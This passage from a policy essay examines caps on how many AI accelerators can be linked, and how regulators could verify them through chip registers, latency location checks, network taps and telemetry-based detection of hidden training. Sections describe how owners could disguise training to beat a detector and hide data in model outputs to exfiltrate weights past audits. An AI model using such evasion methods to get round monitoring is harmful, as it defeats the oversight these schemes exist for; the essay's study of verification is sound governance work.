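A limit that owners couldn't remove would still affect only the chips that had it. For chips already in use, Petrie suggests that governments require a firmware update by law, or make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty. This would give companies that need the next generation of hardware a good reason to comply, but it would do nothing about chips whose owners have already smuggled them or don't plan to buy more from the same manufacturer.

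If the limit needs new hardware, Petrie and Aarne's estimates of the redesign and replacement times add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years. With a start in late 2026, the wait would end between mid-2030 and late 2034 (own arithmetic). The estimate assumes that the stock of chips keeps growing as it has, and slower growth would lengthen the wait.

Old chips can still be dangerous when they are no longer at the frontier. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. At that rate, the chips in use today would make up a sixteenth of the total in 40 months. But 100,000 uncapped H100s could perform about 4 × 10^26 operations in four months, six times Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-5 (own arithmetic). An agreement that relied on new hardware would need some other way to account for the old clusters.

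Chips from manufacturers outside the scheme are harder to deal with, because their number keeps growing. Huawei already sells systems that link 384 accelerators, and an American rule could not make it add a cap. O'Gara and colleagues point out that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have also started designing chips. Those companies are at least subject to American law, but a regulator would have to check several designs instead of relying mainly on Nvidia. Ansari warns that control of chip production may spread beyond a few companies before the necessary protections are ready.

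Encrypted links could keep an outside manufacturer's chips out of a capped pod, since those chips would lack the necessary keys, but the chips could still form a large cluster of their own. If only some manufacturers applied the cap, buyers who wanted to train large models would have a good reason to choose the others.

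## How could an outside party check that the limit is in force?

An outside party would have to verify that the owner has declared every chip, that the limit covers every connection leaving a pod, and that the reported traffic matches what crossed those connections. No existing system verifies all three. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could do so after five years of serious effort. A bandwidth cap should be one of the easier rules to check because the verifier only has to count bytes, but inspectors would still need to enter the building.

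### Counting the chips

A cap on declared pods achieves little if the owner has another cluster elsewhere. The usual proposal is a register that lists each accelerator's identity, owner and location, which inspectors compare with what they find on site. They don't have to check every chip:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − share of chips missing)^(number of chips checked)

If 3% of the registered chips had disappeared, checking 100 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (own arithmetic). But this check would miss chips that were never registered, such as those from manufacturers outside the scheme.

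An inspection also shows only where the chips were that day, as the Malaysian smuggling case shows. Location checks could cover the time between visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within four milliseconds, or two each way, means the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so only a fast reply is good evidence of where the chip is. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine closer to the server could answer for it.

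This method can show which country a chip is probably in, but not which rack. Someone verifying an interconnect limit also needs to know the rack, because moving chips between pods in the same building could break the limit without noticeably changing their location.

Small sites make the count harder. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors have to cover small data centres too. Satellite images and intelligence can help other countries find large undeclared facilities, but a site with a few dozen accelerators would be much easier to hide.

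### Checking the cables

Once the verifier knows where the chips are, it has to find every route by which data can leave a pod. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* recommends keeping the networks for outside traffic, storage and communication between accelerators physically separate. Some data centres run two of these networks through the same switches, so the verifier has to tell them apart using routing information in the data, which is weaker evidence than the position of a cable.

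A cap could make this inspection fairly simple. If the owner removed the backend cables, which aren't needed to serve users, an inspector could easily see the empty sockets. The remaining connections would go through the limiter. Inspectors would also have to look for wireless equipment, since a radio link of 100 megabits per second would carry 12.5 times the data allowed by a cap of 1 megabyte per second (own arithmetic).

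Occasional visits are probably not enough if the owner is a rival state. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, calls for continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cabling of the verifier's devices, and everyone who enters and what they touch. Sensors would monitor the servers for suspicious radio or sound signals. To protect the owner's secrets, the sensors would send the verifier only an alarm.

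Copper cables make it harder to monitor traffic inside a rack. An optical splitter can divert some of the light from a fibre without interrupting the connection, but a device on a copper cable has to receive the signal and send it again. In a research note on taps, Cankaya estimates that this adds a delay of about 60 nanoseconds or more, and expects at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start. Building the monitor into the switch would avoid the delay but require the switch maker's help.

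The verifier doesn't need to see inside the pod if the pod is the whole rack, but does if the pod has to be smaller than the scale-up network, as it would in Google's largest TPU systems.

### Asking the chips

An H100 can produce signed reports about its firmware and settings, which are a form of attestation. The verifier first gives the device a new random number that the report must include, so the owner can't reuse an old report.

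If the cap is part of the firmware, attestation could show that the right version was running when the device signed the report, but not which cables are connected. Attestation also depends on the device's secret key, and attacks in 2025 showed that people with physical access to a server can sometimes extract such keys.

Attestation is more useful to a government that trusts the chip maker than to one that doesn't. Cankaya's system overview argues that rival states are unlikely to trust each other's processors, and notes that researchers have sabotaged a chip during manufacture in a way nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*,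 is also unsure whether the security assumptions behind trusted execution environments are acceptable for this purpose.

Chips can also report how heavily they are being used. O'Gara and colleagues list several signs of frontier training, including the number of accelerators, steady use near full speed, and characteristic patterns of communication. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether readings that Nvidia's GPUs already provide are enough to recognise training. They recorded nine of these readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic. None of the readings reveals the owner's data or code, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the machine.

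A program learned from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models to distinguish training from inference and from other work such as rendering, and it was right 98.2% of the time. Training is recognisable partly because calculating the gradient takes about twice as many operations as running the model forward, and so uses more energy.

The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the program, with 20 families of disguise in total. They tested each family on a version of the program developed without it. Average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed to exploit weaknesses in earlier versions. But five families brought detection below 90%, and accuracy on the hardest ranged from 43% to 87%. An owner who found one of those disguises could presumably keep using it, so monitoring for longer wouldn't necessarily expose the run.

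False alarms would also be a problem. The program wrongly flagged 3.06% of the work that wasn't training. At that rate, a company with 1,000 non-training jobs could expect about 31 false alarms (own arithmetic). A regulator could adjust the threshold to reduce that number, but the program would then miss more training.

Rahman and Tajdari's program can't confirm that an interconnect limit is in force, because none of its nine readings measures NVLink or the network between servers. It is more useful as a supplement, since it could detect training inside a single pod, where the cap has no effect. But if the owner runs the machines, the chips themselves must prevent the owner from switching off or faking the readings. The researchers acknowledge that software alone can't do this. A verifier might depend less on the owner by measuring signals outside the chip, which *Workload Identification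 with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) explores.

### How a network tap scheme works

Network taps provide a record of traffic that doesn't depend on the owner's software. The most detailed design is by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Oxford's AI governance institute published in April. It covers the connections between a data centre and the outside world. Together with Cankaya's system overview, which adds details of the audit, it describes roughly this process:

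1. The owner, or prover, isolates the machines so that all data entering or leaving them has to pass through the verifier's device.
2. The device copies the traffic. It also removes hiding places for secret messages by overwriting unused or arbitrary fields in each packet's header and sending packets out on a fixed schedule.
3. The device calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of each group of packets. Anyone who has the original data can reproduce the hash, but nobody can turn the hash back into the data.
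4. The hashes go to the verifier over a separate fibre. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy, and each side records when the hashes arrived.
5. The prover recalculates the hashes from its own records to make sure that the device sent nothing else.
6. The prover stores the original data, together with a list of the jobs that produced it.
7. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover has to enter the matching data into an isolated audit facility, which hashes it again to confirm that it is the original.
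8. Each side's own computer repeats the declared calculation and checks that it produces the recorded output. The facility releases a result only if the two computers agree.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The prover can see every bit that the verifier's device sends out, and the verifier can check that nobody has altered the hashes on the way. To produce the random numbers that overwrite the headers, each party commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines them, so neither can use the numbers to send a message. Both sides still have to trust simple optical parts, which they can inspect under a microscope.

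If the prover can't produce the data behind a hash, it has failed the audit. A calculation that gives the wrong output is harder to judge, because the cause could be a false declaration or a hardware fault. The system overview recommends that the parties agree in advance how they will investigate. Otherwise, a cheater could blame every discrepancy on a malfunction, or honest mistakes could destroy the agreement.

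The scheme is meant to make cheating too risky, so the auditors don't need to repeat everything. If they sampled one transfer in 10,000, they would have a 95% chance of catching a forbidden run with 30,000 transfers (own arithmetic). Training that rarely synchronises has fewer transfers to find, although each is large and may span many samples.

The design has not yet been built. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. That is far below the 100 gigabits per second of a typical link at a data centre's edge, but fast enough for the caps of 1 to 10 megabits per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose.

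### What the prover could still hide

The largest remaining gap in the Oxford design is that the model's replies could carry hidden messages. Repeating a calculation can give slightly different results because rounding errors depend on the order in which the chip adds numbers, so auditors have to tolerate small deviations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If 200,000 accelerators each generated 2,000 tokens per second, the hidden messages would total 40 megabits per second, enough to copy out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days.

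The gap is much smaller for one pod. At the same rate, a rack of 72 accelerators could send about 1.8 kilobytes of hidden data per second. Sending a heavily compressed update would take almost four months for DeepSeek-V3, but only 34 hours for an 8-billion-weight model (own arithmetic). The design doesn't restrict hidden messages in incoming data, such as prompts, but this matters less for training across pods because each pod also has to send out its own updates.

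Exact repetition would close most of the gap. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that common inference programs can already produce repeatable results without slower settings if the auditor has the right information about the original run. This could include the software version and which requests the system processed together, so the prover would have to record such details as well as its traffic.

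*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* uses the same idea to set something like a bandwidth cap, but one that limits only the data the declared work can't explain, rather than all data that leaves the pod. The verifier picks an output at random and checks how well a permitted calculation predicts it. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for hidden data. This scheme would allow a busy image service much more bandwidth than an ordinary cap, but the auditors would have to repeat some of the service's calculations.

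### A bare cap compared with a full record

Cankaya and colleagues group Scher and Thiergart's bandwidth limit with two other methods that work on the network outside the chip. One is the network tap, one of six layers of verification in a 2025 report by Baker, Kulp and others. The other is Harack and colleagues' "digital perimeter", which also records a cluster's traffic for later checks. A cap built into an accelerator's firmware would fit better in another of that report's layers, monitoring built into the chips.

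| Method | What the verifier receives | Estimated cost | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at each pod's edge | Byte counts | Up to about 0.2% of the data centre (own arithmetic) | Pods exchanged no more than the limit | Training inside a pod |
| Rahman and Tajdari's program | Nine readings per chip each second | No measurable slowdown | Whether a GPU is probably training | Links between servers, faked readings |
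| Tap at the building's edge | Hashes, then audit results | About 0.01%, plus storage | Declared work explains the data leaving the building | Traffic between pods |
| Taps between pods | Hashes or samples of internal traffic | About 0.2–1.5% | Sampled transfers match the declared work | Traffic inside copper-linked racks |

Cankaya estimates in a research note that taps at the edge of a data centre with 200,000 GPUs would need $885,000 of equipment, even if outside traffic were 100 times greater than expected. The data centre would cost around $9.3 billion. Putting the same components at the edge of every 72-chip pod would cost about $16 million, or nearly 0.2% of the data centre's cost (own arithmetic). Simple limiters should be cheaper, because they handle much slower connections and don't have to calculate hashes.

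Storing the outgoing text and the hashes would cost more than the taps at the building's edge, but a cap does not require this archive. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a year of outgoing text would take up 1,260 petabytes, on disks costing about €22.5 million. The hashes would need another 200 petabytes. These are worst-case figures, based on the service sending each token separately in a wrapper of about 200 bytes.

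The wrapper also affects where the cap should go. At the output speed in Cankaya's research note, a 72-chip rack that added a 250-byte wrapper to each token would send 27 megabytes per second (own arithmetic). That is within Lucid Computing's cap of 125 megabytes per second but far above the caps that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest. An operator under one of those tighter caps would have to add the wrapper outside the pod.

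The cap also protects secrets better than a tap scheme, because the verifier never needs to know what a customer asked or which model answered. A tap scheme requires the prover to keep its customers' data and decryption keys for later audits. Its hashes can also reveal information. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and read the replies. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing many packets together.

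A full record can prove much more than byte counts can about how the owner used the machines. With enough audits, the verifier could become confident that declared work had occupied the chips and left little time for anything else. Byte counts can't show whether a pod was serving an approved model, serving a forbidden one or fine-tuning. The system overview argues that totals such as the amount of computing used for training are too coarse to expose secret development. Byte totals have the same weakness. They would be adequate for an agreement that only aimed to delay very large training runs, but not for one that regulated which models people could use.

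Taps at the building's edge can reveal that someone is sending out the results of secret work, but they don't prevent the work. A developer could train a model across pods inside the building and keep it there, but the cap would slow that run from the start. Taps between pods could detect the run, but ordinary training produces too much traffic to record in full. Cankaya's research note suggests sampling 0.01% of the 205 terabits per second that can pass between units of 256 GPUs.

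Using both methods would solve part of this problem. If 256 GPUs were in 72-chip pods, each capped at 1 gigabit per second in each direction, their outside traffic would total about 7 gigabits per second, nearly 29,000 times less than the uncapped figure (own arithmetic). The verifier could record all of it. The cap would limit how much data the pods could exchange, and the verifier could audit the record to check whether the data was really requests and replies. This seems like the best arrangement for a demanding agreement, though it would have both the cap's drawbacks for the operator and the audits' privacy risks.

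The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a stricter standard, under which no existing prototype would justify relying on such checks to slow training.

### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence checks

Companies already have tools that monitor AI hardware, but most serve owners who want to cooperate. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates 20 ways to govern how people use finished models and concludes that the available tools cover capable, uncooperative owners less well than their number suggests. It calls verification the main constraint in all four regulatory scenarios it considers.

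The largest relevant system is probably Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025 for managing data centres. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service. The system works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of accelerators. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also uses attestation to confirm that the components are genuine and their configuration is intact.

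Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's tracking software estimates a chip's location from its readings and from network delay, and that Nvidia had begun to require the system for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status. It remained optional for other customers, and Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from everyone who used the software.

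On 30 November 2026, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Neoclouds will have to provide location information about their Nvidia products for US government audits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to appear before Congress, where lawmakers were examining whether the company had done enough to keep its best chips out of China.

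TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will inspect equipment at customers' sites after delivery, which should catch some chips that never reach the declared building. But Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for companies that refuse to comply. According to TecnoAndroid, it has also not announced when the requirement takes effect or how the audits will determine where the chips are.

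Nvidia says the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a useful start, but O'Gara and colleagues gave a similar figure for one leading developer's H100s. The total also doesn't show how many chips are missing from the system. A company could hide a cluster by leaving its servers out, and only inspections or sales records would expose the gap.

According to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Fleet Intelligence records how well the connections between servers are performing, so that operators can find overloaded or faulty links. These readings might show that a supposedly capped pod was exchanging data at high speed. However, the compulsory audits, as reported, cover the identity and location of the chips, not how they are linked.

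Nvidia says its software only monitors GPUs and can't switch them off or change how they behave, so it couldn't enforce a cap in its present form. To check a cap with it, a regulator would need access to the link readings, a declared list of the chips in each pod, and some assurance that the owner hadn't altered the readings before sending them. Attestation might help provide that assurance if it covered the program that collects the readings as well as the accelerator, but inspectors would still need to look for fast cables that bypassed the monitored connections.

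## What could governments use the limit for, and what do they require today?

As of early December 2026, no US law requires an interconnect limit, and no other country is known to require one. Congress is close to passing a Chip Security Act, but the bill covers where exported chips end up, not how many of them an owner can link. The Commerce Department's newest export rule counts how much computing a foreign customer can rent, regardless of how fast the chips exchange data.

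A government could use the limit as a condition for exporting chips, as part of an international agreement on training, or in a domestic licence for large clusters. A company that had stopped training could also adopt the limit voluntarily. The equipment would be much the same in each case, but very different people would have a motive to remove it.

### Exporting chips for inference

The Commerce Department could license exports that it would otherwise refuse, provided that the chips had a limit on how many could be linked together. The manufacturer would have to build in the limit or supply a limiter with each rack, and the foreign buyer would have to leave it in place. RAND designed the Fixed Set for this arrangement.

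The general idea of loosening export controls in exchange for security features has some support in Congress. Cotton's *Chip Security Act* (2025), the original Senate bill, gives as one reason for the law that the government could allow larger shipments to more countries if such features help to detect smuggling.

Nvidia's H200 seems a poor candidate for the limit, even though the US government already licenses its sale to China case by case. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia has stopped selling it there, and a bill close to passing would block sales of the more advanced Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. A Chinese buyer with state backing would also have the time and skill to take a capped chip apart.

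The cap seems better suited to the five countries for which Commerce began requiring licences in November: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), describes them as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The main worry is that chips sold there will end up in China. A capped rack would be worth less to a smuggler, at least until someone found a cheap way to remove the cap.

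Commerce would still need to know where the chips were, because a cap is much easier to remove in a private laboratory than in a data centre that inspectors visit. It would also have to set the pod size in the licence. The most serious technical weakness is physical tampering after diversion, followed by training inside a single pod.

The cap would also leave inference unrestricted, which may not be what lawmakers want. A 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would require the Defense Department to report on how the Chinese military's Rocket Force uses AI and exploits its access to American and allied chips. A missile force that used trained models for planning could run them at full speed on capped racks.

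### An agreement to halt or cap large training runs

Under an international agreement, each country would impose the limit on the large data centres in its territory, including those of its own government. The limit's usefulness would depend heavily on how high the countries set it.

MIRI's 2025 draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, sets a ceiling of 10^24 operations for ordinary training, which a single GB200 rack could pass in six months. For a pod to take two years, it could have at most about 17 of the rack's 72 accelerators. Those 17 would have around 3.2 terabytes of memory, roughly half of what Lucid Computing's example of a very large model takes up, and they would still pass the draft's lower ceiling for fine-tuning in two and a half months (own arithmetic). Under this draft, the cap could only supplement close monitoring of each pod.

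*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions looser thresholds from other proposals: 10^20 operations per second for a cluster and 10^25 operations for a training run. That cluster threshold is more than 6,000 times the MIRI draft's registration threshold of 16 H100s, and a cluster at that threshold could complete a 10^25-operation run in under three days at 40% of its full speed (own arithmetic). Rack-sized pods would be small enough under a 10^25 ceiling, because one rack would need almost five years to reach it. The limit on linking chips therefore suits an agreement that allows current models but is meant to stop much larger ones.

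The paper recommends total operations over bandwidth as the trigger for a pause, because bandwidth is more complex and varies more between systems. That is sensible for the text of a treaty, but countries could still use bandwidth caps to make an agreed ceiling on operations harder to exceed. The paper's doubts about the cap's long-term value are harder to answer, because training methods that need less communication could make the cap less effective. Any agreement that relied on a cap would need a quick way to tighten it.

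Such an agreement would also need a large organisation behind it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, the last of the three FlexHEG reports, describe an international body with three jobs:

- choosing a security design that all sides trust;
- overseeing chip production and keeping a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres;
- deciding which chips matter enough for AI to need oversight.

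They expect the body to begin with a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing technology, while national intelligence agencies look for violations, as they do with nuclear weapons technology. A limiter on each pod's outgoing cable could be part of that first standard, because it needs no new chip.

Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious groups could probably still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing, but think this would not stop the system from governing the most powerful models. Their conclusion holds as long as the most dangerous models need frontier-scale training, but a few unregistered racks will matter more as algorithms improve.

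A bigger weakness is that a country could leave the agreement. It would keep its chips, and its engineers could start removing limiters and reconnecting cables the same day. Nobody seems to have estimated how long this would take in a large data centre. If it took a few weeks, other countries would have those weeks plus the length of the training run to respond, so the limit would give them some warning but do little to stop the country.

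### Licensing large clusters at home

A national regulator could make capped pods the default for every data centre in the country and lift the cap for licensed operators. The adjustable cap that O'Gara and colleagues describe would suit this. Companies that only served models would not need a licence, while a frontier developer would apply for one and accept conditions such as safety tests or regular inspections.

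Parliament or Congress would have to create the licence, and the regulator would need a register of chips and staff who could judge applications. It would also need a quick procedure for weather services and universities, whose simulations the cap would otherwise slow down.

Tampering is less of a concern domestically than abroad, because the regulator can send inspectors and prosecutors, and employees can report what they see. The bigger problem is that the companies most able to train a dangerous model are also the most likely to get a licence. Once a company has a licence, the cap no longer restrains it, and safety depends on the licence conditions. The cap would mainly stop companies from secretly building a large cluster. That would still be useful, though a developer could avoid the cap by training in another country.

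The Chip Security Act, a current American proposal, would not apply to chips inside the United States. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes another, a draft House bill called the FRONTIER Act, which would set federal safety standards for powerful models while generally letting states enforce laws that are at least as protective. The bill covers models and their developers, not clusters. Malaysia has moved closer to regulating the hardware. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Licensing clusters would require at least that information and a record of how the chips are connected.

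### A company that has stopped training

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has paused training, because its data centres stay busy serving customers and the chips look the same either way. The company could make the pause more believable by capping the links between its pods and letting an outsider check the caps. It would need no new law, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that basic limiters would take a couple of person-weeks, which suggests that it could begin quickly.

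The outsider would need a safeguard that the company could not secretly override, such as holding the key to the limiters' settings or getting an alert when anyone changes them. They would also need a complete list of the company's chips, including any it rents. Otherwise the company could limit the chips in its own data centers and train on unlisted chips in someone else's.

To make the signal convincing, the company would have to cap its research clusters too, because it would give up almost nothing by capping only the racks it already used for serving. Capping the research clusters would be a large sacrifice, since its researchers could no longer run experiments across pods.

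The company could truthfully say that it was not training a much larger model, but not that its models had stopped improving, because reinforcement learning and fine-tuning could continue under the cap. If competitors kept training, the company would face growing pressure to lift the cap, and only concern for its reputation would stop it. The limit therefore seems most useful for a pause that has a published end date or that several companies begin together.

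### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop people from smuggling AI chips to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill followed a congressional committee's finding that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

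In June, Bill Huizenga, the bill's Republican sponsor in the House, offered an updated version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to China or another country of concern. It could be software that answers signals from a server at a known location. Periodic inspections would also count, as would signed statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, so some exporters might comply without adding software.

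Both versions of the bill would also have Commerce study further mechanisms. The differences between them matter a good deal for interconnect limits.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year |
| First study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| What Commerce must study | Protection against tampering; checks on what chips are computing; ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function; other methods | Protection against tampering; other methods of preventing unauthorised use |
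| What happens after the study | Commerce must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Mechanisms that hinder the chip | Not mentioned | Nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require them |

Interconnect limits would have fit naturally into the study under the 2025 bill, since a cap is one way to change how a chip functions. Under the 2026 text, they fit only the general category of "any other method" that Commerce considers appropriate. The department could still study a cap, but it would have no particular reason to.

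The new text also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability, such as kill switches and geofencing. An interconnect limit would hinder a chip, but the text stops short of forbidding one and does not change the department's other export powers, so Commerce might still be able to write a limit into an individual licence. The text excludes chips that mainly route network traffic, so it would not cover the switches where a limit could be implemented.

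If the Act becomes law in December 2026 with these deadlines, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require the first mechanisms and until about December 2030 to require any further ones (own arithmetic). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reaches the same four-year figure for the version the committee passed in March. Rehman, who has no legal training, also points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. The Malaysian smuggling case shows that this criticism is fair.

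Rehman would also require Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, which the June text only allows. Such a record would not limit anything, but all the uses of a cap described here depend on knowing where the chips are. It might be the Act's most useful contribution to an interconnect limit.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost the government only $12 million between 2026 and 2031, if Congress provides the money.

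### The defence bill and the December hearing

Eastland reported, citing anonymous sources, that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the final defence bill. The defence bill would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which contains the 18-month block on Blackwell sales and provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of chips, and the Match Act, which restricts sales of chipmaking equipment. The three acts had reportedly changed very little, but negotiators had not yet released the final text. Both chambers still had to pass the package, as they have passed one every year for more than half a century.

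In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an AI safety advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. The chance is probably higher now, because Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed, agreed that same day.

A scandal at Nvidia gave the bills much of their momentum. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November and returned 11 days later, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). He had admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed is a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (KIOS, 2026)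 reports that Huang admitted to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough until recently, and promised to prepare better for attempts to obtain restricted technology.

Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that cloud companies abroad would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software. Lawmakers and Nvidia are therefore both moving towards tracking where chips are. No member of Congress seems to be sponsoring limits on linking them.

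### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company can rent chips in another country instead of importing them. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to restrict this, and it took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

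The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure the Bureau adopted in 2023. The Vanguard USA cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s, or between four and five GB200 racks (own arithmetic). In four months, 750 H100s could perform about 3.1 × 10^24 operations (own arithmetic), close to Rahman's figure for training DeepSeek-V3. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power without a licence to train a good model, but far too little to train a frontier model.

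Data centres count together if they are linked. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says this includes sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites could do all of that over a slow connection, so capping the link between them would not take them below the threshold. The rule restricts a customer's total computing, so a customer with 100 capped racks would be more than 20 times over the threshold (own arithmetic), even though the interconnect limit would make it hard to use the racks together on one training run.

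The Bureau could connect the two by offering licences above the threshold to data centres with capped pods. That would let a foreign cloud company serve Chinese customers without giving them a training cluster. The Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so someone could still propose this. It would be hard to win support for it now, and the Bureau would have to be confident that the caps would hold.

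Enforcement currently depends on paperwork. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers have to ask whether a data centre's customers come from restricted countries, and a refusal to answer is a warning sign. The rule also applies when someone uses the computing to train or supply models for such customers, and data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. These duties might catch a company that rents openly, but they would be less effective against one that hid behind intermediaries, whereas a technical cap does not depend on knowing who the customer is.

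Commerce may lack the legal power to enforce all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had supported a bill to give it that authority. The House has passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act. Commerce probably has clearer authority to require a cap in an export licence, because the cap would be a condition on the sale of the hardware.

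### Back doors and kill switches

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors (hidden ways into a device) in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips do not and should not have back doors or kill switches (ways for someone else to turn a device off). Many foreign buyers would see an interconnect limit controlled by an American agency as partly a back door and partly a kill switch.

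Whether the cap is a kill switch depends on its design. If the manufacturer fixes the speed permanently at the factory, nobody can use the cap to shut down the chip later. An adjustable cap with expiring licences is much closer to a kill switch, because a regulator could turn the speed down or let the licence lapse. Buyers would find the fixed version easier to accept, but a regulator could not tighten it when training methods improved. This trade-off may have no good solution for exports to countries that distrust the United States.

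Suspicion of hidden weaknesses has some basis. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest open designs that outsiders can examine, such as OpenTitan, an open-source project for security chips. An international review could also require the designers to justify every choice. If that is not enough, rival countries could design the parts together from the start. This may be especially necessary for the tamper-proof enclosure, because physical protections are harder to check mathematically than software.

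For countries that can't cooperate that closely, Aarne and Petrie propose duplicate parts. Each bloc would supply its own security processor, and the device would lock unless the two agreed. Neither side could then use a back door in its own processor to get around the rules. Aarne and Petrie think duplication might raise the cost of the protections from about 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, and they believe the proposal could still be viable at that price.

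A limiter outside the chip would avoid most of these arguments. A malicious one could cut the pod off or copy encrypted traffic, but it could not easily read the owner's work. It is therefore a better choice than a firmware cap when the buyer distrusts the seller and inspectors can visit.

### Who holds the keys

Anyone who can change the cap has power over the companies that depend on the chips. A government could tighten it during a trade dispute or raise it only for favoured companies. Foreign buyers have also recently seen rules change after a sale. Under the November rule, chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the data centre starts using them for restricted customers, according to National Law Review.

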